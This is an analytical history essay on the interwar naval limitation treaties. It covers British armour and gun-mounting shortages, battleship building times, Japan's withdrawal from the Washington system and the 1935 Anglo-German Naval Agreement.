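In July 1923 the Admiralty told the Commons that some armour and gun plant would stand idle and that it was paying no grant to maintain that plant (Hansard, 1923). That November it agreed to pay armour makers an allowance, limited to the cost of keeping three firms going.

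Britain had five armour plants, but a member of Parliament pointed out in Hansard (1926) that one of them could make all the armour the country's cruisers would need until 1931. William Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty, explained in Hansard (1926) that every maker received a share of the orders, at prices that covered the extra cost of producing small quantities. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, who ran naval procurement, had negotiated this premium in 1925 and told other departments little about it. The Treasury protested when the government's auditor found out.

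In the year to March 1929 the Admiralty paid armour makers £89,997 to maintain capacity, according to Hansard (1929). Miller reports that the scheme collapsed after a payment of £60,000 in 1929, when the navy had ordered no armour. Both sums were less than 2% of the £5 million to £6 million a year that the Admiralty had thought necessary in 1921 to keep the whole industry going. The makers also looked abroad, and Papers Past's *Steel Armour* (1928) reported an arrangement for British firms to supply armour for French warships, which angered German steelmakers.

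### What delayed the *King George V* class

Britain ordered the five battleships of the *King George V* class within twelve months. The orders were worth almost as much to private industry as the whole naval programme from February 1922 to September 1931.

A lack of slipways did not delay the *King George V*-class battleships. The official history *Factories and Plant* lists six private shipbuilders with the 900-foot slips that battleships needed, and five of them each built one ship of the class. Vickers-Armstrong built the *King George V* at the Walker yard, which it had already reopened.

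Armour was scarcer. In October 1936 Papers Past's *New Battleships* reported an order for 20,000 tons, worth £6 million, for the first two battleships. Ashburton Guardian's *Known in Germany* (1938) put the armour at 13,000 tons a ship, or 65,000 tons for all five, and the navy needed more for new aircraft carriers and cruisers. Britain therefore bought armour from the Vítkovice steelworks in Czechoslovakia. That supply became precarious when Germany occupied the country in March 1939.

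The gun mountings caused the worst delay. Miller writes that Vickers was the only British firm able to make them from 1925, although Armstrong had also made them before the merger. Each new ship carried its 14-inch guns in two four-gun turrets, which no British firm had built before, and one two-gun turret. The Admiralty had first planned three four-gun turrets, and replacing one with a two-gun turret meant designing a second type. The *King George V* was launched on 21 February 1939 (*Daily Stronger*, Papers Past), about 26 months after its keel was laid, and entered service 22 months later.

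Because of the long wait for mountings, Britain had to order them before it knew whether Japan would accept the 14-inch limit proposed in 1936. When the limit rose to 16 inches the next year, switching to larger guns would have delayed the ships further, so Britain kept the 14-inch guns.

The holiday was only partly responsible for these shortages. Miller blames the Cabinet for failing to act early enough on advice to clear the bottlenecks. The book *Planning and Profits* describes the supply of large guns and armour as a severe problem in 1937, when the government was trying to rearm quickly.

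Admiral Beatty had warned that ordinary shipyards could not replace specialist ones, and he was largely right about this in the Second World War. Merchant yards built less than 5 per cent of the naval tonnage that British shipyards produced between 1939 and 1945. With one exception, large naval yards and the Royal Dockyards built every battleship, carrier, cruiser, destroyer and submarine.

### American navy yards and Japanese rebuilding

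No new American battleship entered service between the *West Virginia* in December 1923 and the *North Carolina* in April 1941. The US Navy built the *North Carolina* and its sister ship, the *Washington*, in its own yards at Brooklyn and Philadelphia. Navy yards had kept busy building cruisers and modernising old battleships, and they did not have to make a profit. Britain's Royal Dockyards also had steady work, but the long slips for new battleships were in private yards.

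American private yards had a harder time. William Cramp & Sons of Philadelphia, a major warship builder, closed in 1927. The treaties temporarily turned private builders towards merchant ships, according to Bassoli (2022) in *Preparation and Execution*, a review of Thomas Heinrich's history of American naval shipbuilding. Bassoli adds that the changing markets of these years helped prepare the builders for wartime work.

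Japan gave its designers practice by rebuilding old battleships. By 1940 its navy had rebuilt all ten of the capital ships it kept in 1922, with new engines, thicker deck armour and, in most cases, longer hulls. It used the last rebuild, that of the *Hiei*, to test the *Yamato*'s bridge tower design. Britain rebuilt fewer ships. One was the *Warspite*, and the firms bidding to make its new engines agreed their prices with each other in advance.

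Rebuilding gave work to hull designers and engine makers but much less to makers of heavy guns and mountings, because the ships usually kept their old ones. This helps explain why Britain's gun-mounting industry shrank more than its design offices.

### Treaty, budgets or slump?

British naval spending fell from £156.5 million in 1919–20 to £80.8 million in 1921–22, almost entirely before the treaty was signed. It then dropped to £56.2 million and stayed between about £52 million and £60 million until 1931. Much of the first fall came from the end of wartime spending. The later stability fits Naval Gazing's argument that treaty limits helped navies resist deeper cuts by giving them a target.

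Most British battleships had entered service between 1915 and 1917, so few would have needed replacing before the mid-1930s. Without a treaty, Britain would probably have built the four battlecruisers of 1921 and perhaps the four more that Beatty wanted. After that, the yards might still have faced several years with few orders.

The treaty let France and Italy start new battleships in 1927, but France waited until 1932 and Italy until 1934. Money and politics could therefore stop battleship building without a legal ban, although neither country had Britain's shipbuilding industry or naval ambitions.

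The Depression came too late to explain the closure at Coventry, the Vickers-Armstrong merger or most of Dalmuir's losses. The effects of the earlier slump in merchant shipping are harder to separate from those of the treaty. Ohta (2021), in *British shipbuilding equipment renewal and Naval production in the interwar period*, describes a worldwide surplus of ships from 1921, just as battleship orders disappeared.

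Company accounts are the best evidence for separating the treaty's effect from the slump's. Peebles concludes that the shortage of naval contracts was the main cause of the Clyde warship builders' financial trouble, and the healthy margins they earned on their few cruisers support him. A stronger test would compare these builders with yards that built only merchant ships between 1922 and 1929. If both groups lost money at the same rate, the slump would explain more of the losses. For heavy gun mountings, the evidence that the treaty did the damage is already strong, because they were used almost only on battleships.

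### Did designers lose their skill?

If the holiday had destroyed the skills needed to build battleships, the new ships should have taken much longer than the old ones.

| Ship | Keel laid | Entered service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mutsu* (Japan) | June 1918 | October 1921 | 41 |
| *West Virginia* (United States) | April 1920 | December 1923 | 44 |
| *Nelson* (Britain) | December 1922 | September 1927 | 56 |
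| *King George V* (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 47 |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 41 |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 |

The British and American ships took less time to build than their predecessors. The *Yamato* took eight months longer than the *Mutsu*, but it was nearly twice the size. The comparison somewhat favors the later ships, because governments were in a hurry to finish them, while Britain had had no reason to rush the *Nelson*.

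Designs took longer to settle. Japanese designers spent more than two years on the *Yamato* and drew over twenty versions. A British hull drawing, Royal Museums Greenwich's *King George V (1939), Prince of Wales (1939), Duke of York*, has alterations dated 19 December 1936, less than two weeks before the first keels were laid. But late changes are common in complicated ships, and the treaty's tight weight limit made every choice harder.

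The finished ships had serious faults. The main guns of the *Prince of Wales* broke down repeatedly when it fought the *Bismarck* in May 1941, less than two months after it was completed and with the manufacturer's workmen still on board. The *North Carolina* vibrated so badly at high speed that the US Navy had to try several sets of propellers. In 1943 a single torpedo exposed a weak joint in the *Yamato*'s side armour and let in about 3,000 tons of water.

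These faults are weak evidence of lost skill, because the *Nelson*'s gun mountings had also given trouble for years, although experienced wartime designers had produced them. New four-gun turrets would probably have had problems even without a holiday, but a larger industry with more than one supplier might have fixed them sooner.

American designers also fitted 16-inch guns to a balanced, fast battleship within 35,000 tons, something Britain had doubted was possible. That doubt was part of the reason Britain had proposed the 14-inch limit. The *North Carolina* carried nine 16-inch guns at about the same speed as the *King George V*, though its armour was designed to resist only 14-inch shells. The next American class, the *South Dakota*, had better protection on the same official tonnage, and Naval Gazing considers it the best of the treaty battleships. Its designers had been through the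 same holiday as the British, but had lighter and more efficient engines.

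## Why did Japan leave, and why did the system end?

Japan left because officers who had opposed the ratio since 1921 took control of its navy in the early 1930s, and the government stopped overruling them. They demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and both refused. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which ended the treaty two years later, on the same day the 1930 limits expired. The United States, Britain and France kept limits on the size of individual ships until the war, but loosened them when Japan would not say what it was building.

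### The quarrel of 1930

Hamaguchi Osachi, who became prime minister in 1929, wanted lower spending and good relations with the West, and a naval treaty served both aims. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, his Cabinet resolved that November to ask for 70 per cent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The London terms nearly met the combined target, but fell short on heavy cruisers and allowed a third less submarine tonnage than Japan wanted.

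Katō Kanji, by now Chief of the Naval General Staff, insisted on 70 per cent in heavy cruisers too. Hamaguchi answered that failure in London could start a naval race Japan would lose. Stimson hinted that the United States and Britain might sign without Japan. Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and the Cabinet accepted the terms. The U.S. Naval Institute history reports that the decision caused a fistfight within the Japanese delegation.

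The dispute then turned to who had the right to decide. Japan's constitution of 1889 gave the Emperor supreme command of the armed forces and, in a separate article, the power to fix their size. The Chief of the Naval General Staff advised him on command without going through the Cabinet. Katō's supporters argued that the size of the fleet was part of command, so ministers could not sign a treaty over his objection. The government held that the fleet's size was a matter for ministers. The Seiyūkai, the main opposition party, sided with the navy, although a win for Katō would have weakened the Diet's control over the armed forces.

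Hamaguchi won that argument. Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the Emperor, supported him. The Privy Council, which reviewed treaties, eventually gave way, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. On 14 November, an ultranationalist at Tokyo Station shot Hamaguchi, who died the following August.

### How the Fleet faction took over

The officers who accepted the limits, later called the Treaty faction, mostly worked in the Navy Ministry, which dealt with the Cabinet and the budget. The Fleet faction, which opposed the limits, was strongest in the Naval General Staff, which wrote the war plans. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the conflict between the two factions from 1922 to its climax over the London treaty.

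Katō Kanji lost his post in June 1930 but became a military councillor, so he stayed on active service and kept campaigning. The Treaty faction had lacked an equally influential leader since Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced several of its leading officers into retirement, including Yamanashi Katsunoshin and Hori Teikichi. The Naval General Staff also gained the main say over fleet size in 1933, which settled the 1930 dispute in its favour.

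Young officers also put pressure on civilians. On 15 May 1932 a group of them, mostly from the navy, murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the Seiyūkai party when it attacked the London treaty.

### The demand for a common upper limit

The 1930 treaty called for a new conference in 1935, and the United States, Britain and Japan held preliminary talks in London from October to December 1934. On his way to London, Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told reporters in America that Japan intended to end the 1922 treaty. Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, told Sir John Simon that nobody should take Yamamoto's statement too literally, according to a telegram from Davis, the chief American delegate.

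Japan wanted to replace the ratio with a common upper limit, a single maximum tonnage for all three navies. It also wanted to abolish or sharply reduce battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it called offensive, and to keep light cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which it called defensive. This suited Japan's plan to wear down an enemy fleet as it approached Japan, since an enemy would need carriers and battleships to attack from across the ocean.

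Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that the Japanese plan would have changed the 5:5:3 ratio to 5:5:5 or 3:3:3, and that equal navies would have made Japan the stronger power because the United States had more to defend. If the United States kept six capital ships in the Atlantic, the existing limits left it level with Japan in the Pacific. A common limit of fifteen would have left it nine ships there against Japan's fifteen, and a lower common limit of nine would have made its position worse, with three ships against Japan's nine.

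Japan's calculation assumed that either rival could send its whole fleet to the Pacific. If the United States did, Japan's nine ships would face fifteen American ones. Lord Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty, rejected that assumption in January 1936, saying that Britain could not strip its other territories of essential defences, as reported in Papers Past's *Naval Powers*. He also objected that a common limit would entitle small countries to match their neighbours' fleets and might encourage them to do so.

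Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Ambassador Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. He denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". According to the press cable *Japan to Act*, in Papers Past, he also offered to discard half the Japanese navy in return for a common limit. The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, expressed regret but accepted that any country had the right not to renew a treaty.

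The second London conference opened on 9 December 1935, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. The American and British governments had put less effort into it than in 1930, when Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald led the British delegation. His successor, Stanley Baldwin, took no part, and President Roosevelt sent Davis and an admiral instead of Cabinet members. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the economic case for limits had also weakened. In 1930 governments had hoped that cutting naval spending would help their economies, but by 1936 many saw warship orders as a way to revive them.

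### A treaty without totals

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936 that set no ratio and no maximum for any fleet. Davis told the Senate that only Britain and the United States had been willing to continue the ratios and maximums. Its limits on individual ships, which were to last until the end of 1942, were in several cases tighter than before.

| Class | Largest ship | Largest gun | Further restriction |
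|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 14 inches, or 16 if Japan or Italy refused | No new ones under 17,500 tons, or with main guns below 10 inches |
| Aircraft carrier | 23,000 tons | 6.1 inches | None on total tonnage |
| Heavy cruiser | – | – | No new ones before 1943 |
| Light cruiser | 8,000 tons | 6.1 inches | Up to 10,000 tons if another navy's cruiser building threatened a party's security |
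| Submarine | 2,000 tons | 5.1 inches | None on total tonnage |

The lower limit of 17,500 tons, which did not apply to small coast-defence ships, left a gap between cruisers and battleships, so the three powers could not build ships like the German *Deutschland*. The treaty also required advance notice of new ships.

Several clauses let the parties respond to countries outside the treaty. In NavWeaps' text, Article 25 applied if an outside power built, bought or authorised a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits. A party that wanted to exceed the limits in response had to tell the others by exactly how much and why. The parties would then consult to keep any departure as small as possible, and after three months each could go ahead. Article 26 covered other changes of circumstance, but allowed a party to alter only its building programme for the year. A party could not use Article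 26 because another party was building within the limits.

The limit on gun calibre could rise without consultation. In January 1937 Britain asked Japan to accept a limit of 14 inches. A State Department telegram shows that Britain planned to say Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had already agreed, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan replied that it opposed limits on the size of ships or guns without limits on numbers. It had a practical reason to object, since a poorer country that could not build as many ships as its rivals might still build better ones. Japan formally refused on 27 March, five days before the deadline, and the limit rose to 16 inches.

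### The *Yamato* and the 45,000-ton limit

In October 1934, the month the London talks began, the Naval General Staff had asked for designs of a battleship with 18-inch guns. Japan expected to have fewer battleships than the United States, so it wanted each of its own to be more powerful. It also expected the Americans to keep their ships narrow enough for the Panama Canal, whose locks were 110 feet wide. The *Yamato*, the battleship that resulted, was about 128 feet wide.

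Japan laid down the *Yamato* at Kure in November 1937 and its sister ship, the *Musashi*, at Nagasaki the following March. The navy hid the hulls behind screens and concealed part of the cost by asking the Diet to fund three destroyers it never meant to build. The false request also misled foreigners who followed the published budgets.

Japan's secrecy was good but incomplete. Before the keel was laid, a State Department telegram from Tokyo reported that naval attachés there thought Japan might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons, which could make existing ones obsolete, and that, according to British information, Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Both reports correctly suggested larger ships and guns, but neither was firm enough proof for a government to publish.

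The three treaty powers sent Japan their enquiry about its battleships on 5 February 1938, when the *Yamato* had been under construction for three months. Rumours at the time gave figures of 43,000 and 46,000 tons. A week later Japan refused and also declined to discuss future limits, the Foreign Office told the Commons (Hansard, 1938). A Japanese Admiralty official had already said that giving the assurances would be a step back towards "the yoke of the ratio system", according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. The three powers treated the refusal as grounds for using the escalator clause, and on 30 June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons, which was still more than 15,000 tons below the weight of the *Yamato*.

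The Second World War ended what remained of the system. Britain and France went to war in September 1939, which allowed them to suspend their obligations, and the signatories never held the conference planned for 1941.

### The American building acts

Three American laws show how differently Congress treated the navy before and after the limits lapsed.

- **March 1934:** the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, with more than a hundred ships over eight years.
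- **May 1938:** a second Vinson act authorised about 20 per cent more tonnage.
- **July 1940:** the Two-Ocean Navy Act, passed a month after the fall of France, authorised a further increase of about 70 per cent, or 1,325,000 tons.

The 1940 increase alone was larger than the whole fleet the treaties had allowed the United States, about 1,186,000 tons under the 1922 and 1930 quotas combined. Japan's allowance on the same basis was about 763,000 tons. The 1940 programme confirmed Katō Tomosaburō's 1919 warning that Japan could not compete with American industry.

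### Which explanation fits best?

Many Japanese resented the ratio as an insult. Matsudaira told Davis in November 1934 that the real cause of hostility to it was the American Immigration Act of 1924, which had excluded Japanese immigrants and branded them as inferior. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) recounts that Roosevelt called this a smoke screen. Matsudaira's account is hard to reconcile with Japan's signing of another unequal treaty six years after the act. Oh argues that Japanese leaders accepted a smaller fleet in return for recognition as a great power, and because they needed foreign loans, until the Depression discredited the whole policy. But the navy evidently wanted more than recognition. In November 1934 Simon suggested recognising Japan's equal status while each power declared its own building programme. If status had been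 the main aim, Japan should have accepted this, but its government held out for a common limit.

The collapse of the Pacific settlement explains the timing better. Katō Kanji had insisted on 70 per cent in 1930, and by 1934 Japan was asking for 100. In between, Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so it had more reason to fear American intervention. This explanation would be stronger if staff papers tied the larger demand to Manchuria. It is weakened by some evidence that officers had always meant to claim full equality, since Katō had argued for a right to it in 1921. A political agreement might still have helped, but Japan wanted to keep political questions out of the naval talks, and Britain suggested a Pacific non-aggression pact to the Americans only nine days before the walkout.

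Japanese officers may also have doubted that the United States would build. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934) thought Japan's naval policy rested on the belief that the United States would never build even up to its treaty limits. Maurer and Maurer likewise argue that Japan's naval leaders thought American politicians lacked the will to use their country's industrial strength. The Vinson-Trammell Act counts against this view, because Japan gave notice nine months after Congress passed it. But the act only authorised ships, and Congress still had to vote the money each year.

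Grew expected Japan to seek a compromise once the Americans had built up to the limits, partly because the army and navy already took 47 per cent of Japan's budget. Japan did not do so, even after the far larger American naval acts of 1938 and 1940. Doubts about American resolve probably made leaving look safer in 1934, but Japan did not return once those doubts were removed. The American build-up may even have encouraged Japan to leave. While the United States stayed below its limits, Japan's actual strength relative to the American fleet was well above the treaty ratio, and an American fleet at full treaty strength would have ended that advantage.

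Davis blamed the design of the treaties. He told the Senate that Japan had rejected the 1922 treaty because it was too rigid, and he hoped a more flexible one would last longer. France's conduct supports his argument, since it refused the quotas of 1930 but signed in 1936 once there were none. However, Japan rejected the flexible treaty too. The timing of the expiry is a stronger argument against the design. The building holiday, the heavy-cruiser delays that favoured Japan and the treaties themselves all ended between 1936 and 1938, so Japan had to decide whether to renew just as the terms were about to become less favourable. To show that this timing mattered, a historian would need evidence that the Japanese navy would have accepted a longer delay in American building instead of equality. Its rejection of anything but a common limit suggests that it would not have.

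Domestic politics explains why the navy got its way. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that leaving made strategic sense for the navy, whose job was to prepare for war, but that the government should have put diplomacy first. It blames flaws in civil-military relations that dated from the early Meiji era, in the late nineteenth century. Some civilian leaders did not want to leave, which supports this explanation. Takahashi Korekiyo, who was again finance minister, said he would resist higher naval spending even without a treaty, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Diplomats and even generals warned against provoking a naval arms race.

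The effect of fear of assassination is harder to assess. Rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi on 26 February 1936, six weeks after the walkout, so his death cannot explain Japan's departure, though it removed an obstacle to the spending that followed. Earlier murders could have influenced ministers, and Grew reported rumours of two more plots in late 1934. But the public also opposed the ratio, partly because of the navy's publicity, and politicians might have yielded to voters as readily as to the threat of violence.

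Okada Keisuke's career is the strongest evidence for the political explanation. As a senior admiral in 1930, he helped persuade the navy to accept the London treaty, yet he was prime minister in December 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty.

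## What happened when Britain made a separate deal with Germany?

On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, although the Treaty of Versailles still barred most of those ships. The ratio did little to restrain Germany, because German yards could not have filled the quota before war began in September 1939. The deal offended France, which the British had not properly consulted. Hitler ended it in April 1939, soon after approving a fleet that would far exceed the limit.

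### A navy outside the treaties

The 1922 and 1930 treaties did not cover Germany, and their limits suited the members only while Germany stayed weak at sea. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany six armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, six light cruisers of up to 6,000 tons, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and banned submarines and naval aircraft. At their maximum sizes, the permitted ships totalled about 108,000 tons, less than a tenth of Britain's treaty allowance.

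In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the limits on the German army and air force. In April the German navy told the British naval attaché that it had started building twelve submarines. Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty, later told the Commons that Germany had also begun two 26,000-ton battleships at the end of 1934. That date was probably too early, since builders laid their final keels in May and June 1935.

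On 21 May Hitler offered to limit the German navy to 35 per cent of British strength. Talks opened in London on 4 June. According to Monsell's statement in Hansard (1935), the German delegates, led by Hitler's envoy Joachim von Ribbentrop, opened by asking whether Britain accepted the ratio permanently, and made clear that the rest of the talks depended on the answer. Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, protested at this opening, but the Cabinet accepted the next day. Simon's successor, Sir Samuel Hoare, exchanged formal notes with Ribbentrop on 18 June.

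### The terms

The text in NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) has these main terms:

- Germany's total tonnage would never exceed 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's. The base was the tonnage the treaties allowed Britain or, once they lapsed, the tonnage it actually had.
- Germany would apply the ratio to each class of ship, unless a later agreement let it exchange tonnage between classes.
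- Germany could have 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, and could go up to 100 per cent after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion". Its whole fleet still had to stay within 35 per cent.
- Building by other countries would not change the ratio. If exceptional building upset the general balance, Germany could ask Britain to look at the situation again.

Monsell told the Commons most of the resulting quotas, as recorded in Hansard (1935). The carrier figure and the British column below follow from the treaty limits.

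| Class | British allowance at the end of 1936, tons | German quota, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 474,750 | 166,163 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 |
| Cruisers | 339,000 | 118,650 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 18,445 at 35%, 23,715 at 45% |
| Total | 1,151,450 | 403,008 |

Germany's capital-ship quota of 166,163 tons was enough for seven modern ships. The three ships of the *Deutschland* class counted as capital ships because of their 11-inch guns, and at a declared 10,000 tons each they used 30,000 tons. The two 26,000-ton battleships used another 52,000 tons. The *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*, declared at 35,000 tons each, used 70,000 more, which left 14,163 tons.

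Germany stayed within the quota only by these declared weights. *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939* (Hoerber, 2009) lists weights for the seven ships that total 184,100 tons, about 18,000 tons over the quota. But the quota rose as Britain built new ships, and the five *King George V* battleships would have added 61,250 tons to it if Britain had kept all its old battleships.

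Germany also had to give up an equal tonnage of other ships for any submarines it built beyond the basic 35 per cent. Matching Britain's submarine tonnage would have taken 34,255 extra tons, roughly the tonnage of one large battleship.

### Why Britain accepted

Monsell's main argument was that Germany was already building and might soon ask for more. In the Commons debate of July 1935, recorded in Hansard's *Admiralty Office*, he asked his critics what they would have done if Hitler had demanded 50 or 100 per cent. The only alternatives he saw to a deal were stopping Germany by force or greatly expanding the British fleet. He also pointed to the failure of slower negotiations over armies. In January 1934 Germany had been prepared to accept 300,000 soldiers, and eighteen months later it had 550,000. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) likewise argued that each German offer the other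 powers ignored led to a higher one.

Limiting Germany to 35 per cent of British tonnage suited Britain's plans for the Far East. Under the 1922 ratio Japan had 60 per cent of British battleship tonnage, so Japan and Germany together would have 95 per cent, and the British fleet could in principle match both. If Germany had been allowed 50 per cent, the total would have been 110. Even at 95 per cent the margin was thin. The calculation left out Italy and British ships under repair, and Japan had already given notice that it would leave the treaty. The Admiralty had told ministers that 35 per cent was the most it could accept for any European navy.

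The Admiralty also cared about which types of ship Germany built. In December 1934 its director of plans, Captain Edward King, concluded that the most dangerous German fleet would be one of submarines, cruisers and ships like the *Deutschland*, built to attack merchant shipping. A small copy of the British fleet would be the easiest to defeat. Applying the ratio to each class of ship pushed Germany towards building such a copy. Admiral Chatfield, by then the professional head of the navy, also wanted all countries to build standard types of ship, so that a rival could not surprise Britain with a new one. Maiolo argues in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39* that these aims made the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval deals with Germany far more rational than earlier historians had thought.

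Ministers also hoped the deal would lead to a general treaty. Monsell compared the negotiations to a jigsaw puzzle in which the pieces kept changing shape, and said fixing two of them was a start. But the notes set no maximum size for a single ship. George Hall, who opened the debate for Labour, thought Britain should have asked for a limit.

Hoerber describes the agreement as a failed first step towards the permanent alliance Hitler wanted with Britain, based on his racial ideas. Hitler expected that if he gave up competing at sea, Britain would leave him free to dominate the Continent.

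### The objections

In April 1935 Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa, in Italy, and agreed to oppose any country that endangered peace by repudiating treaties on its own. Two months later Britain made an agreement with Germany that assumed Germany would repudiate a treaty in this way. According to Hansard (1935), France delivered a protest note in Paris on 17 June and in London on the 18th. Britain signed the agreement that same day. Anthony Eden told the Commons that Britain had sent the French an outline of the terms, which hardly amounted to consulting them.

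Hoare argued on legal grounds that the agreement did not affect any other country's rights under Versailles (Hansard, 1935). Britain had waived only its own objection to the new ships. His argument was legally fair, but France could do little with its rights if Britain would not help to enforce them.

In February, Britain and France had offered to replace the Versailles arms limits as part of a general settlement in which Germany would return to the League of Nations and sign security pacts. Frederick Cocks, a Labour MP, argued that by conceding the naval part separately, Britain gave Germany something it wanted and weakened the other governments' chance of getting anything in return.

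The French parliament's naval commission resolved that France had accepted the Washington limits only because the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's navy, and that France was no longer bound by the Washington limits. Monsell replied that France had been 30 per cent weaker than Germany at sea before 1914 and would now be more than 40 per cent stronger. Winston Churchill, then out of office, answered that tonnage figures did not account for the age of the ships. Much of the French fleet needed replacing, while Germany's would be new. France later used the deal to justify starting more battleships than its allowance covered.

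Critics also doubted that Germany would keep its word. The agreement provided for no inspection, and Churchill was astonished that the Admiralty had not known that Germany was laying down battleships. Before the First World War, everyone had believed it impossible to do this undetected. The old method of checking had a real weakness, because German builders were entitled to work on 10,000-ton ships, so signs of a large armoured hull did not prove a breach.

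Submarines caused the most anger, because they had nearly starved Britain in 1917. Germany promised to follow rules protecting merchant crews. Churchill asked why Germany wanted so many submarines if it meant to keep this promise, since he said escorts could now protect battleships from them. He called faith in the promise "the acme of gullibility". On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning.

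Churchill wanted Britain to refer the offer to the other powers and use the breach of Versailles to bring them together, rather than reject it outright. Monsell feared that Germany would demand more if Britain delayed, and the history of the army talks supported him. But British and German experts both thought that Germany could not build up to 35 per cent before 1942. Britain could therefore have spent some weeks consulting France without facing a larger German fleet, though Germany might have raised its demands.

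The House rejected Labour's motion against the policy by 247 votes to 44. Papers Past reported that Admiral Beatty, in the House of Lords, was grateful that Britain would have at least one country with which it need not compete. Lord Ponsonby replied that the deal was an agreement to rearm.

### The agreements of 1937

Two years later, on 17 July 1937, Britain signed separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union. These extended to them the 1936 London treaty's limits on individual ships, including their size, and its exchange of building plans. Both agreements were to last until the end of 1942. When the London powers raised the battleship limit in June 1938, Britain and Germany amended their agreement on the same day.

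The two agreements affected each other. The Soviet Union did not have to report on its ships in the Far East, since Japan was reporting nothing. It also won an exception allowing it cruisers with guns above the 6.1-inch limit. Germany's agreement in turn let it build more 8-inch cruisers in certain circumstances, but its 35 per cent quota in that class, about 51,000 tons, left room for only five.

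In December 1938 Germany claimed the extra heavy cruisers and full equality in submarines, citing a Soviet threat. British and German officers met in Berlin on 30 December for the "friendly discussion" that the 1935 notes required before Germany could exceed 45 per cent. The British could not refuse the submarines, because they had conceded the right three years earlier.

### Hitler ends the agreement

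In January 1939 Hitler gave the navy first claim on money, labour and materials for Plan Z, a fleet built around ten battleships. At 35,000 tons each, they would have totalled 350,000 tons, more than twice the 1935 quota. On 31 March Britain promised to defend Poland's independence. Germany responded on 27 April by denouncing the naval agreement (*Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, 1939, World War II Database), and Hitler announced the decision to the Reichstag the next day.

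Germany argued in the memorandum that it had offered the ratio in the belief that the two countries would never fight again, and that Britain had removed the agreement's basis through "encirclement". Germany ended the ratio and the exchange of information but promised to keep the limits on ship sizes. The promise was worth little without the information, and Germany had already broken the limits with the *Bismarck*.

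Britain's reply, World War II Database's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939), pointed out that the notes called the agreement "permanent" and contained no right to leave. The only general ground for changing the ratio was abnormal building by other countries, and even then Germany had to consult Britain first. The British were right about the text, but the permanent agreement gave less warning of Germany's exit than the temporary 1922 treaty had given of Japan's. Germany left at once, while Japan had left under a clause that kept it bound for two more years.

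### Restraint or cover?

Germany entered the war well below most of its quotas. Hoerber's list shows 125,882 tons of capital ships in service, including two ships from 1908, or 76 per cent of the quota on the 1936 base. Germany had one heavy cruiser and six light ones, less than half the cruiser tonnage allowed, and no aircraft carrier. Its 57 submarines, about 30 of them small coastal boats, totalled roughly 23,000 tons at their declared weights. That was close to the 45 per cent limit but less than half of what equality with Britain allowed.

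Germany's fleet was below its quota, but this does not show that the quota restrained it. German shipbuilders lacked slipways, skilled workers, steel and foreign currency, and until 1939 the army and air force had priority over the navy. Hitler dropped the ratio when he adopted a plan that would have exceeded it, so it lasted only while it did little to limit his plans.

The rules for separate classes may have done more. Without them the German navy might have built more submarines in the 1930s, and its submarine force in 1939 was close to the 45 per cent limit, which is consistent with this. But Hitler wanted battleships anyway. In 1938 a German staff officer, Hellmuth Heye, advised building a fleet to attack merchant shipping. Senior officers took up the idea, but Hitler overruled them. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises Maiolo as finding that Hitler played into British hands by ignoring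 his naval staff. To credit the agreement instead, a historian would need German records showing that the navy wanted more submarines but did not build them because of the limit.

The charge that the agreement gave Germany cover is stronger for diplomacy than for shipbuilding. Germany had begun building submarines and battleships before the talks, and no government proposed to stop it by force, but Britain gave them legitimacy by signing. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, calls the deal an important first step in appeasement and notes that it embittered relations with France when the two countries needed to stand together. The Stresa front would probably have collapsed anyway, since Italy invaded Ethiopia that October. Britain could have secured much the same ratio with less damage by bringing France into the talks before accepting it.

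## Did the limits save money and delay war, or leave the signatories unready?

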